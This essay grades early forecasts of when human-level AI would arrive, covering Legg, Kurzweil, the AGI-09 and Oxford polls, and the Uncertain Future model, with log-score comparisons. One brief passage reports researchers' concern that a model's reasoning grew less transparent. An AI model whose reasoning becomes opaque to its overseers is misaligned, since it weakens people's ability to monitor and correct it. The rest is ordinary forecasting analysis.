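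In 2011 he was less sure about the sudden jump. He thought the people who understood a human-level system would probably scale it up past human ability, and that it would start to improve itself only after that. From there, progress "could be very fast, could be impossible". He also warned Kruel of an arms race if companies or governments began to "secretly panic" about AI.

In 2023, Legg estimated a 70% chance of solving the safety problem by 2028. That date has not yet passed, but recent evidence from his own company is discouraging. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Financial Times, the DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan saw a worrying decline in the transparency of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning.

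### Right about the date, wrong about the brain

In 2023, the writer gwern, who had logged Legg's supercomputer forecast on a public prediction site, judged that everyone except Legg had been wrong about the prospects and timing of deep learning. He recalled that neural networks were so unimpressive around 2008 that even their most enthusiastic supporters could show little more than good results on handwritten digits.

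But gwern also thought Legg had been wrong about important things. He attributed half of Legg's confidence to the growth of computing power and half to excitement about discoveries in neuroscience. On the neuroscience view, DeepMind needed only to fit together the brain-inspired parts as computers got faster, but most of its research in that style was later abandoned or forgotten. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, owes very little to the brain, and gwern suspected that even the design matters less than scale.

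This is mostly fair, though it blurs a distinction Legg made. He was enthusiastic about what neuroscience had found about reward but doubted how much it could reveal about the cortex, where he trusted machine learning. Large networks trained on huge amounts of data have since performed many of the functions he assigned to the cortex. Reinforcement learning has also become a standard part of training, as he expected when others told him it was irrelevant. But developers adopted it because it worked on their models, and they probably would have done so even if nobody had studied dopamine.

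Legg's academic work came closer to the method that succeeded than his forecast did. Patel pointed out that Legg had suggested in his 2008 thesis testing a machine's intelligence by how well it compresses text or fills in missing words, which is close to how developers train language models. Legg agreed and connected the idea to AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. AIXI combines a perfect predictor of sequences with a search for the actions that bring the most reward, so an extremely good predictor has most of what a general agent needs. If Legg had based his dates on this argument in 2009, gwern would have had much less to criticise.

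The neuroscience seems to have affected Legg's confidence more than his date. He settled on 2025 before he knew much about the brain and kept that date after learning more. Without the neuroscience, a reasonable forecaster might have had the same central years with a wider spread, which would have answered much of Shulman's objection.

### Minimal AGI

Legg didn't define "roughly human level AGI" in 2009, and his thesis couldn't supply a definition either. It measured a machine's intelligence as the sum of 2^(−K) × V over every environment that a computer could simulate, where K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment and V is the reward the machine can expect there. Simpler environments therefore get more weight. Nobody can calculate this sum exactly, the weights depend on which programming language one uses to measure K, and the measure doesn't include a threshold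 for human-level intelligence.

Legg told Kruel in 2011 that "human level" is "a rather vague term", because a machine will be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. In 2023 he told Patel that an AGI is a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do. To test for it, he would start with a very broad set of tasks and then invite people to look for anything that a typical person can do and the machine can't. If they failed, he would say, "Okay, we're probably there."

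The "minimal AGI" Legg described in December 2025 is nearly the same idea with a stricter test. The Decoder reports that the human teams would have months to search and access to every detail of the system. He gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

Legg repeated his estimate of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026), and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test. According to 凤凰网, Legg said that it was too early to declare AGI and that he wasn't convinced Astra met even OpenAI's own standard, which is the ability to do most economically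 valuable cognitive work.

His 2009 post also predicted that when human-level AI came, "sceptics will deny that it's happened". Sceptics have appeared, and Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) gathered responses from several in Australia. Legg is now a sceptic himself. But people would deny that AGI had arrived whether it had or not, so the prediction can't be scored until something other than their denials settles whether it has.

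Legg has kept his estimate at 50% for fifteen years, but doing so implies a large change of mind. Each year without human-level AI should lower a forecaster's probability that it will arrive by 2028, unless other evidence raises it. On the interview's figures, someone who learned only that it hadn't arrived by September 2026 should have cut that probability to between 9% and 16%. To stay at 50%, Legg must either have seen strong evidence that AI was on course or be forecasting an easier event.

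The second explanation has some merit. His 2025 scale separates minimal AGI from the more demanding "full AGI", a distinction he did not make in 2009. A reader of the old post could reasonably have pictured a machine as capable as the best people. If that was the event he meant, he would now expect it in about 2031 to 2034, assuming that minimal AGI arrives in 2028. Those dates fall between the 73rd and 84th percentiles of his 2009 distribution, which is later than he expected then but well within his range.

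In other respects the new test is stricter. "Roughly human level" suggests that a few gaps would be acceptable, whereas a system fails the new test if a hostile team finds one ordinary mental task it can't do. In 2023 Legg thought models might have such a gap because they had nothing like episodic memory, the fast learning that lets a person hear a name once and remember it the next day. Developers have since given models ways to save notes and look them up, which helps, though a grader could dispute whether this is the same ability. A lenient reader of the 2009 wording might say that Astra is already roughly human-level, one year after Legg's most likely date, but Legg has declined that credit.

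The strongest sign of continuity between the two is that Legg, when Patel read out his December 2011 forecast, defended it as his current view without mentioning any change in the event being forecast. It seems fair to grade the 2009 forecast by minimal AGI, since ordinary human ability is the most natural meaning of "roughly human level" and Legg accepts the comparison. An arrival in 2028 would then fall at about the 60th percentile of his distribution. If minimal AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2036, he will have missed a range to which he gave 90%. He also expects criticism sooner if it is late, and told Patel that someone will say in 2029, "Shane, you were wrong," and that he will answer that he only ever said 50%.

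## Group surveys and wide ranges, 2009 to 2012

In 2009 Legg could name only a handful of people who shared his dates for human-level AI. In two conference polls from the same period, most respondents expected it later than he did. Other members of the community gave very wide ranges or stopped naming years.

### The AGI-09 survey

AGI-09, a conference for people trying to build general AI, took place in Washington in March 2009. Seth Baum, Ted Goertzel and Ben Goertzel, the developer of Novamente, surveyed 21 participants. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that eleven worked in universities, six of them as doctoral students, and that all but four of the 21 were actively doing AI research.

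Goertzel and his colleagues asked when AI would solve problems as well as a third-grader (aged eight or nine), pass the Turing test, do Nobel-quality science and become superhuman. Participants gave dates for several levels of confidence, plus a best guess. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* treats the best guess as the 50% date. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) lists the median answers for the first three milestones. The last column below shows where each outcome falls if the probability rises evenly between the dates.

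| Milestone | 10% | 50% | 90% | Outcome | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-grade problem-solving | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 | Reached on written exams by about 2023 | 22nd |
| Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 | Five-minute version passed in 2025 | 20th |
| Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 | Arguably reached in mathematics in 2026 | 20th |

The median forecast for a machine passing the Turing test rises from 10% at the end of 2020 to 50% at the end of 2040, an average of 2 percentage points a year. A pass in 2025 therefore falls at the 20th percentile, earlier than the group expected but well within its range. However, it is unclear which test participants had in mind. The organisers told those who asked to think of a one-hour conversation, because a chatbot might pass a five-minute test through trickery. The machines that passed in 2025 did so in five-minute conversations.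 If only the one-hour version counts, nobody has shown that a machine can pass, and the group's forecast implied a 78% chance of no pass by the end of 2026, for a log score of −0.25.

The third-grade milestone has a similar problem. By 2023 language models did well on exams for students about to enter university, so they could have passed a written test for eight-year-olds. One participant had anticipated that a machine might pass such an exam through advances in language processing "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child". Someone who took the milestone to require the whole range of a child's abilities would not count it as met either.

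Nobel-quality science is the most debatable milestone. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but the AI solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is work of at least that standing. A grader who requires a discovery in physics, chemistry or medicine could reasonably say that the milestone has not yet been reached. The forecast probability of that outcome was about 80%.

Superhuman AI has not arrived. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, a blog post about the survey, Elhefnawy (2010) counted eleven participants who expected it by the 2040s and nine who answered "never". Five expected it within twenty years, according to destinyland's summary on the technology site Slashdot, *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, so their forecasts run until about 2029. The nine "never" forecasts cannot be confirmed at any date.

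On lenient readings of the first three milestones, the group of general-AI specialists was too pessimistic, although both Elhefnawy and AI Impacts suspected that such a group would be too optimistic. This is weaker evidence than three separate results would be, because large language models reached all three milestones.

The participants were also asked to imagine that general AI had $100 billion a year in funding, though a typing error changed this to $1 billion for some. Their forecasts moved by only a few years. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers, and several thought so much money would slow the field down because scholars would turn to fundraising and administration. The largest technology companies now spend more than $100 billion a year on data centres, much of it for AI, and the field has not slowed down. Money mattered more than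 the group expected because it could buy computing power, which proved very useful even without a new theory of intelligence.

One participant thought money could achieve much more. In a blog post also called *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), he wrote that a well-designed project would almost certainly reach human-level AI in ten years on $2 billion to $4 billion. He proposed giving many teams $10 million to $30 million each, then moving the money towards whichever did best. No government tried this, so his forecast, like Goertzel's ten-year one, was never tested.

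### The order of the milestones

The median dates put third-grade ability first, then the Turing test, then Nobel-quality science, with fifteen years between the first and last. On the lenient readings, AI reached all three in that order, but within about three years.

The medians also hide strong disagreement among the experts about both the timing and the order of the milestones, as Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) found in *How long until human-level AI?*, the full write-up of the survey. The experts agreed only that superhuman AI would not come before the other milestones, a prediction that has held so far.

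Some participants expected AI to produce Nobel-quality science before it passed the Turing test. One argued that a machine clever enough to pass would have to "skillfully hide such mental superiorities". Another thought it would need all the intelligence of a Nobel-winning AI and also have to fake human irrationality and emotion. The participant with the $2 billion plan said in the survey that he saw no good reason to spend time and money teaching a computer to seem less intelligent than it is.

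They had identified a real obstacle. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, interrogators usually identified GPT-4.5 as the machine unless it was given a persona that hid the extent of its knowledge. But a page of instructions was enough to remove the obstacle, so nobody had to develop a separate ability.

These participants may still be right about the order. The blogger had always assumed that the judges would know enough about psychology, the brain and AI to expose a machine quickly. If the test requires judges like that, or an hour of conversation, then AI solved a Millennium Prize problem before anyone showed that it could pass the test.

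### The Oxford poll

The Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on machine intelligence in January 2011 and handed out a questionnaire. Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 responses, from about 41% of attendees. Philosophers, computer scientists and AI researchers made up most of the group.

The questionnaire defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that could "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Participants gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that such a machine would exist, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress.

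| Chance of human-level AI | Earliest answer | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Latest answer except "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2015 | 2020 | 2028 | 2030 | 2080 |
| 50% | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2080 | 3050 |
| 90% | 2050 | 2100 | 2150 | 2250 | 10,000 |

Two more people thought it impossible, and three put the chance that it would ever happen between 50% and 90%.

Legg told Kruel in the same year that he saw an even chance of human-level AI by 2028. The median participant in Oxford gave a 10% chance by that date, and no participant there gave even odds before 2030.

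Bostrom and Sandberg also asked respondents to name a milestone that would mean human-level AI was no more than five years away. Many named the brain of an animal, such as a mouse, rat, dog, crow or monkey, or finally that of a toddler. On this view, researchers would copy or match these brains one after another until they reached the adult human brain. AI instead progressed from text to research mathematics without going through any of these stages.

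Two other participants named milestones that may since have been reached. One named the Turing test or a simulated primate brain, and the other gave a list of sufficient signs that included AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones. If the five-minute Turing test pass in 2025 counts, the first answer implies human-level AI by 2030. If the results of autumn 2026 count, the second implies it by 2031. Both dates are about twenty years earlier than the group's median, so these forecasts will test whether such milestones are reliable warnings.

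The last question was how likely IBM's Watson computer was to beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in a match to be played within a month. The participants' median answer was 64.5%, and no one went above 90%. Watson won, which gives the median answer a log score of −0.44, better than the −0.69 of a coin toss. The median was fairly cautious, but one question can't show whether the group was generally too cautious about AI. Sandberg and Bostrom recommended taking the whole poll with "a large grain of salt", since the participants had chosen to attend and some came in visiting groups that probably shared opinions.

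### Did the wider community expect later dates?

The group surveys gave later dates than the famous forecasts. The Oxford median of 2050 is about two decades later than Legg's date or Kurzweil's 2029, and thirty years after the end of the Singularity Institute's range. The AGI-09 median for superhuman AI must also have been late, because nine of the 21 people answered "never".

People further from the community expected even later dates. At the 2006 AI@50 conference, organisers asked a selected group of academic AI researchers when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. According to Goertzel and colleagues, 41% said more than fifty years and another 41% said never. In 2007 the futurist Bruce Klein asked online when AI would surpass human intelligence and got 888 replies. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* gives the median reply as between 2030 and 2050. It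 also lists a 2005 survey by Bainbridge with a median of 2085. These surveys asked about different events, but their results fit the idea that people who thought AI was close were more likely to join groups that discussed it.

However, the early dates were never typical of the community's leaders. Bostrom put less than 50% on superintelligence by 2033. He later criticised even the expert surveys for giving too little probability to late dates, and thought a 10% chance of no human-level AI by 2100 was too low. Muehlhauser largely agreed. By then, the best-known people at the Oxford and Berkeley institutes were at least as cautious about early dates as the survey respondents, though Legg was an exception.

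### The Uncertain Future

One group at the Singularity Institute tried to replace single-date forecasts with *Uncertain Future*, a web application that asked people for their beliefs about separate parts of the problem and calculated what those beliefs implied about when human-level AI would arrive. *Uncertain Future* dates most of the work to the summer of 2008 and the release to December 2009.

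Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009), in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, gave two main reasons for building their forecasting tool. Futurists usually described one future, and psychologists had found that even experts were overconfident in specific scenarios that were easy to picture. Extending a trend could also mislead, because the conditions behind it might change. They wanted users to assign a probability to every possibility, including those the users considered unlikely. Many users then found that they had given less than half of the total probability to the future they had regarded as the main one.

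The model included two routes to human-level AI. "Neuromorphic" AI would copy the brain in enough detail to reproduce its intelligence, even if the programmers didn't understand how it worked. "Non-neuromorphic" AI would be built from a theory of intelligence. Users entered a probability distribution for each factor, such as how long Moore's law would last, how much computing power a copied brain would need and when neuroscientists would know enough to copy one.

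The model treated these inputs as independent. Suppose a user gives a 50% chance that computers will be fast enough to run a copied brain by 2040, and a 40% chance that neuroscience will be ready by then. This route needs both, so the chance of neuromorphic AI by 2040 is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. If the same user gives the other route a 30% chance, the chance that at least one route succeeds is 1 − (0.8 × 0.7), or 44%. This is less than the sum of the two chances because both routes might succeed.

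Users then adjusted the result for events outside AI. A nuclear war might interrupt research, and a method such as selecting embryos over several generations might speed it up by producing smarter scientists. Each run of the model ended with human-level AI, a catastrophe or the year 2070.

The builders admitted in The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* that independence was the weakest assumption. If a brain copy has to include every neuron, it will need both more computing power and better scanning, so a delay in one makes a delay in the other more likely. In the example above, if the two ingredients always came early or late together, the chance of neuromorphic AI by 2040 would be 40% instead of 20%. The builders noted that a general tendency to be too optimistic or pessimistic about technology would have the same effect, and that the true distribution should therefore have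 more probability at both extremes than the model gave it. Users could change the model's numbers but not its structure, so they also couldn't account for the possibility that the model itself was wrong.

The builders supplied ready-made distributions as starting points, based on what well-known figures had said. Converting a statement into a distribution could change its meaning a lot. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave AI its name, wrote in 2002 that human-level AI might take five years or 500, though he doubted it would take 500. The builders turned this into a distribution with a median of about 2150 and less than half a percent on the first five years after his statement. They gave Bostrom a median of about 2050. Their log-normal curves started in 1950, so about 13% of Bostrom's probability fell on years before 2010, even though human-level AI was known not to have arrived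 by then. With those years excluded, the Bostrom distribution gives a 17% chance of arrival by the end of 2026.

### Yudkowsky stops naming years

In January 2001, Yudkowsky told a man to count on a singularity before 2025. About a decade later, when an interviewer asked him about timescales, he said he had no logical way of knowing and was reluctant to make up an answer. He thought it was easier to judge whether an intelligence explosion would happen than when.

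One critic called this hypocritical, because Yudkowsky had written that people shouldn't use "I don't know" to avoid giving probabilities. A defender replied that a person who really doesn't know should spread the probability widely, and that Yudkowsky had such a distribution. He recalled Yudkowsky saying roughly that about half of his planning effort went to scenarios where the singularity came before 2040 and about half to later ones, though the defender wasn't certain of the year.

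The critic replied that even odds by 2040 is a fairly definite view. Spread evenly over the thirty years from 2011, it comes to about 1.7% a year, or 27% by the end of 2026. He thought someone truly ignorant of the date would assign less probability to the near future and should feel correspondingly safer.

Planning effort is also a poor measure of probability. The Uncertain Future's builders advised users to give the cases that mattered most extra weight in their decisions, not in their probability estimates. Yudkowsky could have followed that advice and devoted half his effort to early scenarios while believing they were less likely than late ones, since an early singularity would leave less time to prepare. An acquaintance who discussed the question with him in 2014 reported that Yudkowsky didn't expect human-level AI within twenty years, which is consistent with a median of 2040 or one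 much later.

Both accounts are second-hand, but they suggest that Yudkowsky's expectations had moved more than a decade past 2020, the end of the range he gave in 2002. That range was too early, so the change improved his forecast.

### Can a wide range fail?

In a 2012 chapter on the intelligence explosion, Muehlhauser and Salamon warned against two kinds of overconfidence, but their statement can't be scored as a forecast. They considered it misguided to be 90% confident that AI would succeed in the coming decade, and also wrong to be 90% confident that it would not arrive this century. Taken literally, this requires a probability below 90% by the early 2020s and above 10% by 2100. Someone who gave human-level AI a 1% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 could satisfy both conditions, and so could someone who gave it 80%.

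They also described a method that does give numbers. It treats each year since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where AI research began, as the toss of a weighted coin that decides whether human-level AI arrives. Nobody knows the weighting, but by the end of 2011 the coin had come up "no" 55 times in a row. If the yearly chance of arrival were 10%, the probability of that run would be about 0.3%. If the yearly chance were 1%, the probability would be 58%, and if it were 0.1%, 95%. The history is therefore strong evidence against a high yearly chance, but it hardly distinguishes between low ones.

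Treating every weighting as equally likely at the start gives a chance of 56 ÷ (56 + *m*) that human-level AI does not arrive in the next *m* years. The chance of arrival is then 21% by the end of 2026 and 50% by 2067.

The table compares these forecasts with the 2009 version of Legg's forecast. It assumes an even spread between the dates people named. The events and starting years differ, so small gaps between the scores mean nothing.

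| Forecast | Chance by the end of 2026 | Score if not yet | Chance of arrival in 2028 | Score if it arrives in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford poll, median | 9% | −0.09 | 0.6% | −5.2 |
| Bostrom, as the Uncertain Future's builders read him | 17% | −0.19 | 1.1% | −4.5 |
| Weighted coin | 21% | −0.24 | 1.1% | −4.5 |
| Yudkowsky's split at 2040, as recalled | 27% | −0.31 | 1.7% | −4.1 |
| Legg, 2009 | 50% | −0.70 | 6.0% | −2.8 |

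Nothing that has happened so far could have counted much against a forecast with a wide range. If human-level AI still hasn't arrived at the end of 2026, that will be only slight evidence for the Oxford group's forecast over Legg's, because the group gave that outcome less than twice the probability he did. The group's range runs to 2150, so it can't be shown to end too early until after that year.

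But a wide range can still score badly if human-level AI arrives early. Legg gave 2028 more than ten times as much probability as the Oxford median did. If human-level AI arrives that year, the date will fall within the Oxford group's range, but the group will have a poor log score because it considered that date very unlikely. The complaint about wide ranges is therefore correct for the percentile test but mistaken for the log score.

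The best defence of the wide ranges is that they matched what people knew. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, found that expert predictions varied widely and looked no different from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had failed. The most common forecast was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. A reader in 2012 had no good way to tell which expert to believe, and the history of the field suggested that most confident experts would be wrong. The Uncertain Future's builders added that being too unsure is a safer mistake than being too confident. It is a serious error to give a one-in-a-million chance to something that later looks 5% likely, but a minor one to give 5% to something that better-informed people consider nearly impossible.

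This justifies the width of the ranges better than where people centred them. Someone who knew only how long researchers had been trying, and used the weighted coin, would have given human-level AI a 23% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. The median participant in Oxford gave it 10%. A starting assumption that favours low yearly chances would narrow the gap, but ignorance alone didn't require such a late forecast. Many participants must have had some other reason to think human-level AI was far away.

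## What the better forecasts had in common

Legg's 2009 forecast will prove more accurate than the Oxford poll if human-level AI arrives in 2028, and less accurate if it arrives in the middle of the century. Many comparisons between the early forecasters depend on the arrival date, but a few do not.

### Scores for three outcomes

The table below gives the probability each forecast put on three outcomes, with the log score in brackets. In the first, graders accept the argument of Chen and his co-authors and date human-level AI to 2026. In the second, human-level AI arrives in 2028. In the third, it hasn't arrived by the end of 2040.

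Most of the forecasters never gave a full distribution, so a grader has to fill in the rest. Even survey answers that state several probabilities need a number of judgement calls before they become a curve, as Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out. The scores here rest on these assumptions:

- For Legg's 2011 interview, the two polls and Yudkowsky's split at 2040, probability rises evenly between the dates they gave.
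- The Singularity Institute put 90% on 2005 to 2020, spread evenly, and 10% on later years. Vinge put 90% on 2005 to 2030, spread evenly, with 5% before and 5% after.
- Half of the probability beyond the end of a range falls in the next ten years, and half of the remainder in the ten years after that.
- A single date is the median of a log-normal curve that ends its first half with the named year. The curve starts in the year after publication and has the same σ as Legg's 2009 forecast, 0.35, because he is the only one of these forecasters who published a spread.
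- The AGI-09 poll's dates for the Turing test stand in for human-level AI. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* also gives 2040 as that poll's median.
- Every forecast counts as a forecast of human-level AI, although Vinge and the Singularity Institute named something more demanding.

| Forecast | What it gave | Arrives in 2026 | Arrives in 2028 | Not by the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
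| Legg, 2009 | Mode and mean | 6.9% (−2.7) | 6.0% (−2.8) | 4% (−3.2) |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | One date, 2029 | 5.0% (−3.0) | 5.0% (−3.0) | 14% (−2.0) |
| Legg, 2011 interview | Three probabilities | 4.0% (−3.2) | 4.0% (−3.2) | 28% (−1.3) |
| Vinge, 1993 | Range, 2005 to 2030 | 3.5% (−3.4) | 3.5% (−3.4) | 2.5% (−3.7) |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | One date, 2021 | 3.5% (−3.4) | 2.9% (−3.5) | 5% (−2.9) |
| Moravec, 1999 | One date, 2040 | 2.0% (−3.9) | 2.3% (−3.8) | 50% (−0.7) |
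| AGI-09 poll, 2009 | Three probabilities | 2.0% (−3.9) | 2.0% (−3.9) | 50% (−0.7) |
| Yudkowsky, about 2011, as recalled | Even odds by 2040 | 1.7% (−4.1) | 1.7% (−4.1) | 50% (−0.7) |
| Bostrom, as the Uncertain Future's builders read him | Full curve | 1.1% (−4.5) | 1.1% (−4.5) | 67% (−0.4) |
| Weighted coin, 2012 | Full curve | 1.1% (−4.5) | 1.1% (−4.5) | 66% (−0.4) |
| Oxford poll, 2011 | Three probabilities | 0.6% (−5.2) | 0.6% (−5.2) | 68% (−0.4) |
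| Singularity Institute, 2001 | Range, 2005 to 2020 | 0.5% (−5.3) | 0.5% (−5.3) | 2.5% (−3.7) |

Goertzel's forecast of ten years and Yudkowsky's 2010 target are missing because they were conditional. Bostrom's "less than 50%" by 2033 is too vague to give a probability for any one year.

The forecasts rank in almost the same order whether human-level AI arrives in 2026 or 2028, so the dispute over whether today's systems already count as human-level has little effect on which did better. If human-level AI has not arrived by 2040, most of the order reverses. That outcome would favour the Oxford poll over Legg's 2009 forecast by about sixteen to one, a larger margin than Legg's forecast would have over the poll if human-level AI arrived in 2028. Kurzweil and Moravec would also swap places, as would Legg's two forecasts.

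Some results hold for all three outcomes. The forecast in Legg's interview scores better than Vinge's. Yudkowsky's view from about 2011 scores better than the Institute's 2001 range, so his change of mind was an improvement whenever AI arrives. His 1996 calculation from computer hardware also scores better than that range, which he helped to produce five years later. The calculation borrows Legg's spread, but that doesn't fully explain its advantage, because giving the Institute's "2008 or 2010" the same spread would lower its score for 2026 to about −7.5.

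Other results are fragile. Legg's 2009 forecast scores higher than Vinge's in every column, but Vinge's would score higher in the last one if by "surprised" he meant a 10% chance at each end. Kurzweil's high place depends on the borrowed spread. With a spread twice as wide, he would score −3.7 for 2028, behind Vinge, and −1.2 for no arrival by 2040. Vinge and the Institute also assigned some probability to years before 2010, which the later forecasters didn't have to do. Leaving those years out would raise Vinge's and the Institute's scores by about 0.3.

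Legg's interview forecast is the safest in the table. It doesn't have the best score for any of the three outcomes, but it is the only forecast that stays within 0.9 of the best score for all of them. It combined an early median, 2028, with a 10% chance of a date after 2050.

### How the methods compare

The weighted coin makes a useful baseline because it needs no knowledge of AI. A method that can't beat it has added nothing.

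Hardware extrapolation easily beats the coin if human-level AI arrives in 2026 or 2028. The top six forecasts in those columns all relied at least partly on the growth of computing power. But Yudkowsky used the same trend to forecast 2021, Kurzweil 2029 and Moravec 2040, while Bostrom concluded only that superintelligence by 2033 was worth taking seriously. They roughly agreed about the hardware but disagreed about how much computing power a mind needs and how long the software would take after that. This disagreement was also the main issue in the 2021 dispute over brain-based estimates.

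Confidence in one's own design did worst. The Singularity Institute loses to the coin whatever happens.

If AI arrives soon, the AGI-09 participants score better than the coin and the Oxford participants score worse. If AI hasn't arrived by 2040, the Oxford poll scores slightly better than the coin, but the difference is too small to matter. A 1972 poll did better than that period's reputation for hype would suggest. According to Muehlhauser, 27% of the 67 British and American computer scientists polled expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected it later still. If the answers were spread evenly within each group, the median date was about 2014. Some of the era's most famous predictions were for dates decades earlier.

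Polls also tend to give later dates than public statements. AI Impacts compared surveys with statements by similar people and found a difference on the order of a decade. For example, the median answer in the AGI-09 survey was 2040, while the median in public statements by researchers working on general AI was 2033. People with surprising views have more reason to publish them, which is a good argument for trusting polls more. But if AI arrives in the next few years, those people will have been closer than the polls.

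Forecasters who deliberately gave wide ranges avoided very bad scores but rarely outscored the others. The Uncertain Future's version of Bostrom was built from a detailed model of experts' beliefs, but its scores are almost identical to the coin's.

### Four possible explanations

The better forecasters may have tracked something they could measure. Moravec, for example, followed the price of computing and got several dates for cheap hardware roughly right, decades ahead. But Yudkowsky also extended a measured trend in his 1996 calculation, and he was too early by at least five years. Measuring an input helps only if the forecaster also has a sensible way to get from the input to AI. In their 2012 study, Armstrong and Sotala similarly distinguished progress by "grind", which people can forecast quite well, from progress that needs new insights, which they can't. They counted most hardware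 arguments as grind arguments but objected that the people making them often hadn't shown that AI needed no new insights.

The objection that AI needed new ideas as well as more computing power was fair, but the hardware forecasters still did well. Researchers found those ideas, including the transformer, while computing power was growing, and much of the progress then came from scale. Moravec had argued that this would happen, while others assumed it without argument.

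There is little evidence here for a second explanation, that stating a distribution makes people forecast better. Legg is the obvious example, but he had held his date of 2025 for about ten years before he attached any probabilities to it, so the distribution can't have produced the date. The Oxford participants gave three probabilities each and rank second from last if AI arrives in 2028. Stating a distribution does let other people score a forecast fairly.

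Forecasters with a project of their own to promote were not consistently worse than those without one. Yudkowsky's dates for his own AI did miss by much more than his dates for a world without it. But Legg kept the same central date after co-founding DeepMind in 2010. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports that, in predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for people working on general AI, 2051 for other AI researchers, and 2101 for people outside both AI and futurism. If human-level AI arrives in 2028, the first group, which had the most to promote, will have been closer than the other two. Todd found that over the past 18 months, AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while forecasters with much less at stake expected slower progress than occurred. Reading "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have turned the leaders' claims into good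 forecasts.

A narrower version of this explanation still holds. Yudkowsky's dates depended on his own untested design working, whereas Legg expected many groups to be in the race, and his dates did not depend on DeepMind winning it.

The last candidate is luck. It again fits Legg, who predicted the right decade while relying partly on neuroscience that turned out to matter little, as gwern observed. Luck is a much less likely explanation for Moravec's hardware dates, since he got several of them right. But a shared habit can also produce lucky forecasts. If people in every decade say that AI is about twenty years away, those who say it about twenty years before AI arrives will seem to have had foresight.

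### Armstrong and Sotala's study

Armstrong and his co-author Kaj Sotala, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked for this habit. They started with 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. This made the predictions easy to compare but discarded their ranges and probabilities. Vinge's range, for example, becomes 2017, which has already passed.

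Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 predictions they judged to be by experts with 33 by non-experts. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of the non-expert ones. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They concluded that experts had no visible advantage. One popular explanation for the cluster is that a date 15 to 25 years away is close enough to make a researcher's work sound relevant but too distant to embarrass her during her current career.

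They also tested Kelly's idea that people predict AI just in time to save their own lives. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation between forecasters' ages and how many years away they predicted AI was.

The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced it to the public spreadsheet, which had no column for whether a person was an expert. It had eight columns for how people had reached their predictions, and one of these, "expert authority", contained exactly 62 entries. That column covered experts who gave no reasons beyond their own judgement, and non-experts who relied on experts. An expert who used a model or an argument was counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and the roboticist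 Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups. Goertzel appeared only among the non-experts, while a journalist who had written about AI for *Life* magazine was counted as an expert.

Armstrong redid the analysis with four groups. This time, 54% of researchers working on general AI put AI 10 to 25 years ahead, as did 47% of futurists, 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of everyone else. Half of the "everyone else" group put it more than 75 years ahead, compared with 8% of the general-AI researchers. The groups no longer looked alike, though each was very small. Armstrong thought the cluster was still there in every group except "everyone else".

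In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction but defended the broader conclusion that AI experts are poor at predicting when AI will arrive. He gave three other reasons for it: experts disagreed widely, many past predictions had failed, and psychologists had found that people develop real expertise only under conditions that this task lacks. Experts do best on repeated tasks with quick feedback, but forecasting the date of human-level AI involves a single event, and most forecasters get no feedback for decades.

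### Do the 2020s change the conclusion?

Forecasts that come true in the 2020s wouldn't by themselves show that the experts had skill. Someone who always says "16 to 25 years" would have given 1981 to 1990 when writing in 1965 and 2021 to 2030 when writing in 2005. The first answer was badly wrong and the second may be right, though the method is the same. Legg's and Kurzweil's forecasts both fall in that 16-to-25-year range, since Legg settled on 2025 around the turn of the century, about 25 years ahead, and Kurzweil's 2029 was 24 years ahead in 2005.

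At the end of 2011, Legg's date was 14 years away, and he kept it. Someone who always forecast AI the same number of years ahead would have moved it to about 2030. That is some evidence that Legg believed his argument, though he may just have been stubborn.

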